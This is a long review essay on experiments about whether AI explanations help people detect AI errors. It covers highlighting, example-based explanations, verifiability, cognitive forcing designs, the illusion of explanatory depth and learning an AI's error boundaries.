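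Another group saw the verdict with the same number of words shaded at random. They followed the AI in 73.4% of cases, significantly more often than people who saw only the verdict. People who saw the real shading followed the AI in 78.7% of cases, so they were not responding only to the presence of colour. But the published figures imply that people who saw the real shading accepted about 79% of right verdicts and 74% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

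Some participants saw the shaded words without any verdict and did slightly better than chance. One had noticed in a practice example that the fake review was full of "my" and "I". Lai and Tan suspect that the shading would not have helped without the practice examples, because people also need to know why a word matters.

In the hotel-review task, people could gain a lot by accepting more of the AI's verdicts. That strategy would fail in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), which deliberately included many Wikipedia comments that the AI had misjudged. The 480 participants guessed what share of other readers would call each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The AI was right on only 37.5% of the comments, while people working alone were right on 54.4%.

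People who saw only the AI's prediction scored 52.5%, and those who also saw the toxic words highlighted scored 52.4%. The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often, 53.5% and 53.3% of the time. A shorter version of the highlighting did no better, nor did marking words from a list of offensive terms. Adding highlights to the prediction did cut the time people took per comment from about 12 seconds to about 10, the same as without any help.

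People who saw highlighted words without the AI's prediction missed 35% of toxic comments, compared with 28% for people working alone. But they wrongly judged 13% of harmless comments to be toxic, compared with 18% for people working alone. The AI highlighted nothing in comments it classified as harmless. Carton and colleagues think readers concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. When people saw both predictions and highlights, they questioned "toxic" predictions somewhat more but more readily accepted "harmless" ones, which had no highlights to dispute.

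Explaining what a post means may work better than highlighting its words. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) gave moderators short written explanations of the prejudice a post implied, which they could compare with the post's wording. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, explanations by experts raised accuracy by 7.2%, and explanations by GPT-3.5, a far weaker language model than today's, raised it by 2.4%.

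### A model with nothing hidden

An AI can also be simple enough for users to see all of its workings. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model added up fixed amounts for features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the final price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, but both versions gave the same prices for nearly all of the apartments.

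In the first experiment, people who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing what price it would predict. But they did not follow its estimates more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see this figure, and therefore the cause of the error, corrected the estimate less than those who saw only the price. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole United States.

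The cause seems to have been too much information, with the numbers apparently drawing people's attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who could see its workings then corrected the error better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings almost disappeared.

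### Examples help when they include the AI's record

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared saliency maps with nearest examples. They asked 320 people whether an AI had labelled photographs correctly. It was wrong on two thirds of the photographs, in half of those cases because the researchers had altered the pixels slightly to fool it. Everyone saw the AI's confidence, a definition of the label and three random photographs of the thing it named. Some also saw an explanation:

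| Added explanation | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the AI | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The unrelated heatmap came from a separate program that finds the main object in any photograph. On everyday images, people did about as well with it as with heatmaps of what the AI had used. They did significantly better on these images with nearest examples than with the unrelated heatmap or Grad-CAM, but on dog breeds they did significantly worse with nearest examples than with no explanation.

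This reversal probably has to do with how the researchers chose the examples. All three came from the category the AI had named. If the AI mistakes one household object for another, anyone can see that the examples don't match the photograph. But if it confuses two similar dog breeds, the examples show dogs much like the one in the photograph, and they look like confirmation to someone who doesn't know the breeds.

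Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for an ordinary mix of unaltered everyday images, most of which the AI labels correctly. People scored up to 88.8% on these with heatmaps, compared with 84.8% with confidence alone. Heatmaps could have improved accuracy when the AI was mostly right, but not when it was mostly wrong, because they made people more willing to accept its labels. The altered photographs may also explain part of the difference.

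In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested prototypes and saliency maps with nearly 1,000 participants in a project called HIVE. Explanations led people to trust wrong answers as well as right ones. Chen and colleagues note that prototypes caused less overreliance than feature attributions. They also note that participants had to rate how similar each prototype was to the image. The rating may have made them look for differences.

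Chen and colleagues' own experiment gives the clearest account of how examples can help. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting either incomes from personal profiles or professions from short biographies. Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was a LIME attribution for half the cases and, for the other half, the two most similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases.

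| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With two labelled examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants could not have reached 71% by copying the true answers of the examples, which would have given them 60% to 63%.

Examples made it easier for people to form their own view. LIME coloured words in the biographies themselves, and several participants skimmed those words instead of reading the text. One said the highlights made them "think less". The examples appeared separately, so people could read the case first and ignore the explanation if they already felt sure. When people had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 24 of 38 cases with examples, compared with 13 of 31 with LIME.

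Examples could also warn people directly that the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in 78 of the decisions people made with examples. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong about both similar cases, and people reached the right answer in 20. In the other 55, they reached it only 14 times. Errors on both similar cases were a very reliable warning, since they never appeared when the AI was right, but they appeared for fewer than a third of its mistakes.

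The experiment was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them more attentive than usual. No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the gain over working alone may partly come from the answer itself.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found a different effect for examples without this record. In its experiment, 274 people identified birds with help from an AI that was right on 7 of 12 photographs. The example explanations were two similar photographs, shown without the true species or the AI's prediction. People who saw them abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one about 21% of the time, compared with 11% for people without explanations. They also switched to right advice more often, 49% of the time compared with 41%, but the experiment could not establish this difference. Final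 accuracy was similar, at 65% with examples and 67% without explanations. Adding SHAP highlights to the examples did not help, and accuracy in that group was 63%.

Chen and colleagues suggest a similar reason for an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, in which examples had no advantage over feature attributions. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the AI had classified correctly, so people never saw it fail on a similar case.

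Highlights on examples can even make a wrong label look more plausible. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) describes a photograph that an AI labelled "lemon" although the official label was "pot pie". People in the study rated such errors as slightly more correct when the explanation highlighted the relevant part, in this case the pulp of a lemon. This was reasonable, since some of the pictures could fit more than one label.

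### Rules, counterfactuals and forecasts

There is less evidence on counterfactuals. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested two related kinds of explanation on people choosing insulin doses with an AI's advice. One gave the rule that separated the recommended dose from the alternative, and the other gave examples from past situations. Rules helped people understand the system a little better, but both kinds led them to follow wrong advice, and neither improved their decisions.

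In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) tried an explanation that compares the available choices. In a pilot experiment, 121 people decided on 12 loan applications with an AI that was right on eight. Some saw how much money the AI expected them to gain or lose by lending and by refusing. They tended to follow its recommendations more often than people who saw no explanation or a feature attribution, especially when the AI was wrong. The forecast and the recommendation come from the same model, so if the AI is wrong about the borrower, it will also be wrong about the profit.

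### When two assessments agree

Highlights show what information an AI used, but seldom whether the AI was right to use it. Newer displays that break an AI's answer into parts have the same problem. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, all 240 participants saw the language model's combined verdict on each price, and half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications.

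Each participant judged 16 cars. The photograph and specification verdicts agreed on half of them and disagreed on the other half. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time in both halves, which meant that agreement gave no information about whether it was right. People still treated it as a good sign:

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
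|---|---|---|
| Agreement: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreement: wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreement: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreement: wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the verdicts agreed, showing them made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. People became no better at telling the two apart, since the rates give a d′ of about 0.23 with the verdicts hidden and 0.17 with them shown. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

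People may have ignored the disagreement because nothing in the display explained what it meant. Even participants who saw written reasons got a separate argument for each verdict, with no explanation of why the verdicts differed. They also never found out whether their decisions were right, so they could not learn how informative a disagreement was. In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors, and the experiment can't show whether people would then learn to use it. Agreement would still be weaker evidence than it looks, because both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same mistake.

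## When do people check an explanation, and can they be made to?

An explanation can expose a mistake only if someone checks it. Few of Bansal and colleagues' participants said they had checked the explanations, and researchers disagree about why.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Working through every explanation takes effort, so people rely on a general impression of how good the AI is. An AI that gives reasons makes a better impression, whatever the reasons are. This would explain why even random shading on hotel reviews made Lai and Tan's participants more willing to follow the classifier.

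Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they could gain from it, though not always consciously, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and catching an error is worth 10 points. The average value of checking an answer is then:

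0.20 × 0.80 × 10 = 1.6 points

A person does better to check an answer if the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 1 point, but to accept it unchecked if the effort is equivalent to losing 3. An explanation that reduces the effort from 3 points to 1 therefore gives people a reason to start checking, while one that takes as long to read as the problem takes to solve does not.

If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the same check is worth 0.4 points, which is too little to justify checking even if the effort counts as only 1 point. People therefore have less reason to check an AI as it improves, and they may miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Higher stakes give them more reason to check. If catching an error is worth 50 points, checking the more accurate AI is worth 2 points.

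Checking can also lead people to reject right answers. With the AI that is wrong 20% of the time, suppose a person who checks mistakenly rejects 10% of the right answers and loses 10 points each time. These mistakes reduce the average value of a check from 1.6 points to 0.8, which is less than the 1 point the person gives up to check. People who can't tell good reasons from bad ones gain little from checking them.

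### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test this idea on 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, but people could reach only one, and a simulated AI recommended an exit. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error.

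The first study varied the difficulty of the mazes. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The drawn route made no difference on easy mazes, where people could quickly find the exit themselves. On the hardest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The researchers had expected it to reduce overreliance on medium mazes too, but didn't find that it did.

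In the second study, a new group got the route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn route, on both medium and hard mazes. The written route contained the same information, but people had to trace it through the maze step by step. They did no better or worse with it than with the answer alone, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI more.

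A third, exploratory study made the errors more obvious. One version of the drawn route stopped at the wall (16 people saw it), and another turned blue after crossing it (15 people). Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer, but the groups were small. The blue line is also unrealistic, because an AI that could detect that its route went through a wall could have looked for another route.

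In the fourth study, 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher.

The last study measured how much pay people would give up to get an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer or, at first, 50 for doing it with an explanation as well. The pay for using the explanation fell each time someone chose it and rose each time they declined it. After five choices, the offer showed roughly how much they would give up. People gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

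These results show that effort and reward affect how often people accept wrong answers. It is less clear how far they apply outside mazes, because a drawn route contains everything needed to check the answer, while highlighted words or a list of important features do not. The researchers had previously started two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because highlighting the answer didn't seem to have a large effect. They suspect even the longer passages were too easy to skim for the answer.

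### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match can take a long time, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border. Psychologists had also found that a group member with the right answer to a maths puzzle can often convince the others, because they can see that it works.

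Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can verify its explanations. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right about only 10% of images, but its explanations let users tell exactly which answers are right. Someone who gets 80% of images right without the AI would accept those answers, judge the other images themselves, and get 82% right overall.

The same type of explanation can be enough to verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to check whether the rest of the review is negative.

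Fok and Weld compared this idea with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't allow verification, and the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In three more, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the pair did outperform both, but they also did so without the explanations. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations allowed verification only in the remaining five, and in all five the pair did better than either alone. All 29 results fit the idea, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. A stronger test would make that judgment in advance.

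They also acknowledge that checking an explanation can often confirm an answer but not refute it. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. Similarly, an AI can give a bad reason for a right answer, and a user who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. A user who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch to find out whether the answer is right.

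Fok and Weld predict that people sometimes need explanations of the alternatives as well. If the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, showing only the route to the AI's chosen exit doesn't help much, because the user can't compare it with the others. Showing the shortest route to each exit would let the user check the answer at a glance.

### Visual puzzles and law questions

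The experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* partly test this argument. Their participants were university students in technical subjects, paid for each right answer. Some solved visual puzzles by working out which pattern of shapes was missing from a grid.

The three-stage experiment used puzzles of this kind. Seeing an explanation raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but didn't raise their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation, so on balance the explanations didn't help them correct the AI's mistakes.

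A second puzzle experiment divided 100 people into five groups of 20. People working alone were right on 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups given AI advice were right on 53.5% to 60.5%. Written explanations, heatmaps and probabilities gave no significant advantage over the answer alone. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw a probability for each option, but the difference in error correction across the four groups with advice fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

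Another weakness of the comparison is that the groups differed in more than the type of display. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answers and explanations in one group, while a smaller network trained on such puzzles supplied the answers for the heatmap and probability groups. The group that saw only answers got half its answers from each model. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group so that the AI was right on six out of ten in every group.

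On law school admission questions, explanations helped a great deal. Another 80 people answered ten questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six:

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
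| With the model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The rationales raised people's accuracy well above the AI's 60%. People accepted more right advice and corrected more wrong advice, so a greater willingness to accept the AI's answers can't alone explain the gain. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Fok and Weld's argument fits the contrast between the two tasks. A reader can check a written argument against the text of a law question. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate it back into shapes, much as they would have to trace a written route on the maze itself. The prompt for the law questions also asked the model to explain briefly how each of the four options related to the argument. If participants saw all four explanations, they could compare the alternatives, as Fok and Weld recommend.

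But being able to compare an argument with the text can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, were also short written arguments and helped much less. The model's rationales may have been better. The result is promising, but it needs a larger replication because each group again had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which may be a copying mistake.

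### Making people think first

When people won't check an explanation on their own, designers can add a step that makes them stop and think. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, planned pauses and instructions to rule out an alternative diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended a swap and estimated how much it would reduce carbohydrates and how similar the two ingredients tasted. On a quarter of the meals, the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

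In the ordinary version, people saw the recommendation and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. The researchers compared this with three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** people saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people made their own decision first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation.

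The three designs gave similar results, so the researchers combined them:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap when AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

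With cognitive forcing, people accepted the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, down from 64% without it. But their overall accuracy across the meals didn't improve, and when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also gave them slightly lower scores for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but these two differences were not significant. Across the designs, people tended to handle the AI's errors best when they trusted and liked the system least. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore end up with the one whose users miss the most AI errors.

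The benefits seemed larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate at which they chose the best swap from 2% to 11%. The rate for everyone else rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The two groups gained about equally at choosing which ingredient to remove.

Most reliance experiments use a sequential design, which is the same as the "update" design and is therefore a form of cognitive forcing. Their results may understate how often people accept wrong answers when they consult an AI before trying to answer themselves.

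### Partial and contrastive explanations

Another way to make people think is to leave some of the work to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. They received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarizing research on cognitive forcing, reports that partial solutions work better than no explanation but less well than complete ones. This may be because checking takes more effort when a person sees only part of a path and has to work out the rest first.

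Withholding information also doesn't help people consider other answers. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing designs still explain only the option the AI recommends, so people have to find arguments for the alternatives on their own.

To give a contrastive explanation, the AI predicts the answer a person is likely to give and explains why its own is different. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this on 628 people. Those who saw contrastive explanations became better at deciding on their own than those who saw ordinary, one-sided explanations, and their accuracy with the AI didn't fall. This is evidence of learning, which could help people notice errors later, but it doesn't show that they got better at rejecting wrong advice.

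### Better judgment or less acceptance?

A forcing design can reduce overreliance simply by making people accept less advice of any kind. In the meal experiment, the published averages allow a rough check. Exactly a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, so the results for all meals and for the AI's errors also give the results when it was right:

| | Explanation | Explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|
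| Ingredient to remove: right advice followed | 72% | 67% |
| Ingredient to remove: wrong advice followed | 64% | 48% |
| d′ | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Whole swap: right advice followed | 46% | 41% |
| Whole swap: wrong advice followed | 30% | 26% |
| d′ | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling whether the AI had picked the right ingredient to remove. For the whole swap, they followed less of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, and were no better or worse at telling the two apart. These estimates come from rounded averages, so small differences in d′, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, mean little.

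The same problem appears with language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on two law school admission questions and on estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Everyone first answered alone. Some then saw ordinary advice, and others saw one of three altered versions. One added a reminder to verify the information, one highlighted words for which the model had low confidence, and one gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

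On the law questions, all three versions made people reject more wrong advice. With the highlighted words or the missing answer, people also seemed to follow right advice less often, although this drop was not statistically significant. Only the reminder improved both rates. On the jars, no version reliably improved appropriate reliance. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, leaving out the answer made people ignore more of the helpful advice.

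Bo and colleagues' main measure divides the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. This ratio can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. A person who follows 93% of right advice and 73% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.3, and one who follows 80% and 50% has a ratio of 1.6, but both have a d′ (a measure of how well they tell the two apart) of about 0.85. The reminder's effect on the law questions is more convincing because people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Still, none of the three versions significantly changed people's final accuracy, and each person answered only two law questions. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

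Forcing designs, which try to make people check AI advice, can fail. *AI Watchdog* mentions an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three such designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice.

Because forcing takes time and annoys people, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and a warning system flags 20 answers, including four of the wrong ones. The error rate among the flagged answers is 20%, so with the same values as before, checking one is worth 1.6 points, compared with 0.1 for one of the other 80. An interface could then make people stop only at the flagged answers, provided that the warnings pick out most of the errors.

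## Does feeling that one understands an AI help one predict its mistakes?

People who know where an AI tends to fail can decide which answers to check. This knowledge is part of their mental model, their beliefs about how the AI works and where it goes wrong. Designers hope explanations will improve mental models, and people who see explanations often say they understand the AI better. Several experiments have compared this feeling of understanding with what people can predict about the AI.

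### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. The illusion was smaller for facts such as capital cities, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion for devices again in three studies with 607 people.

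*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together. A general loss of confidence may also explain some of the fall in ratings. Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion.

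Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using AI explanations. Participants played the part of private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. The display used SHAP values to colour each applicant's details red if they raised the estimate and blue if they lowered it. After exploring it, people described in writing how the AI worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. Forty people did this under supervision and 107 did it online on their own. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 along the way:

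| Average rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing only the AI's predictions | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, people answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly under supervision and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. The online group's final ratings of their own understanding were lower than their ratings before they saw any explanation. Supervised participants spent more than twice as long exploring the display as the online group, and nearly half of them lowered their rating right after trying to describe the AI. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions.

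The colours may have made the AI look simpler than it was, because the same detail could count differently for another applicant. Some participants generalised from a few striking cases, concluding for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed other details that mattered.

### Preferred explanations and useful ones

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people what they think of them, or by testing whether people can predict the AI's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether either method identifies the explanations that help with real decisions.

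A simulated AI judged whether the fat in a photographed meal was above a certain percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the same judgement themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice and saw both kinds of explanation in turn.

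| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's decision | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making their own decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making their own decisions preferred and trusted explanations that listed ingredients, but they caught more of the AI's errors when the explanations showed similar meals. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.1 with similar meals and 0.8 with ingredient lists. This difference did not appear in how well participants felt they understood the AI, which was the same with both explanations. It did not appear in the prediction task either, where people predicted 64% of the AI's decisions correctly with each explanation.

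Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's decision but can skip it when making their own. Ingredient lists took more thought, so people may have accepted the AI's advice rather than work through them.

People who saw an explanation rated the AI as more helpful than people who saw only its answer, and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%).

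Even an empty explanation may make people feel that they understand. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told that the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if given the empty reason that the researcher had to make copies.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had thirty people use a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six with real explanations and two with none. When the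 app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did. The groups were tiny and there was no correct choice of lunch, so the experiment shows only that empty explanations might increase trust and acceptance. Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments include a group with empty explanations, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of having any explanation.

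Explanations that make little sense can lead people to underestimate an AI's accuracy. This happened in an image-classification experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), even though participants had seen how often the system was right.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand matched how well they understood the information in it. But they were poor at judging what was missing from the explanations they found easiest, and predicting a mistake on a new case can depend on that missing information.

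### Predicting what the AI will do

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people learn to predict an AI's output. In one test, people studied examples with explanations, then predicted the output for new inputs. The new inputs had no explanations because these could have given the answer away. In the other test, people saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input.

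One study compared five ways of explaining a model's answers about film reviews and income profiles, and found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME helped people predict the model's answers on the income profiles, and prototypes helped them predict how an edit to the input would change its answer. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

Even someone who can predict an AI's output needs some idea of the right answer to recognise a mistake. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw how a simple model worked were best at predicting its prices but worse at correcting its most obvious error.

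*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether plain-language explanations help people find an AI's limits. The AI answered questions about images, and the researchers sometimes gave it a black-and-white version so that it couldn't see the colours. The explanations didn't help people notice this limitation. They made the AI seem more competent, whether or not it was doing well.

### Learning where an AI fails

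People can also learn an AI's weaknesses from experience. An AI's error boundary is the set of cases where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied what makes this set easy to learn. An AI that fails only for young patients with low blood pressure has a simple error boundary. If it also fails for old patients with high blood pressure, the boundary is more complex. Either boundary is consistent if the AI always fails for patients inside it and never for others.

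They tested these ideas with a game in which an AI judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right judgment and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting pays off only if the AI is right more than 80% of the time on objects of that kind:

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents

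Players couldn't judge the objects on their own, so they could do well only by learning where the AI failed. One player faced an AI that failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player stopped accepting the AI's judgments on small red circles but kept accepting them on small blue ones. Several losses later, the player realised that colour didn't matter.

Players did better when the error boundary was simple and when it was consistent. Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns. Unlike many real users, the players had the advantage of finding out after every decision whether they had been right. The researchers also left out the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so the results describe the more successful learners.

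An invented example with the same payments shows why a less accurate AI can be more useful. One AI is right on 90 of 100 objects, but its errors follow no pattern. A player who accepts all its answers earns 200 cents. Another AI is right on only 80, but it is wrong on exactly the 20 small circles. A player who has learned this accepts the other 80 answers and earns 320 cents.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a similar advantage in a battle game. The researchers made an AI stop attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood the fault were better at choosing when to use the AI and could avoid the fault by luring enemies out of that part of the map.

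An update to the AI can make this knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an update can make an AI more accurate and still harm the decisions people make with it. Suppose the AI that failed on small circles improves from 80 right judgments to 90, but now fails on ten large squares. A player who still distrusts the AI only on small circles accepts 70 right judgments and ten wrong ones, so their earnings fall from 320 cents to 120. Developers can reduce this problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right.

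The pattern of generative AI's errors may also be surprising, because a model can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how 577 people respond to this. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

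People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If people bid what they expected to win, these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool's success rate in the demonstration had varied much more, from 90% to 50%. (The comparison is rough, because people had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked the risk of losing money.)

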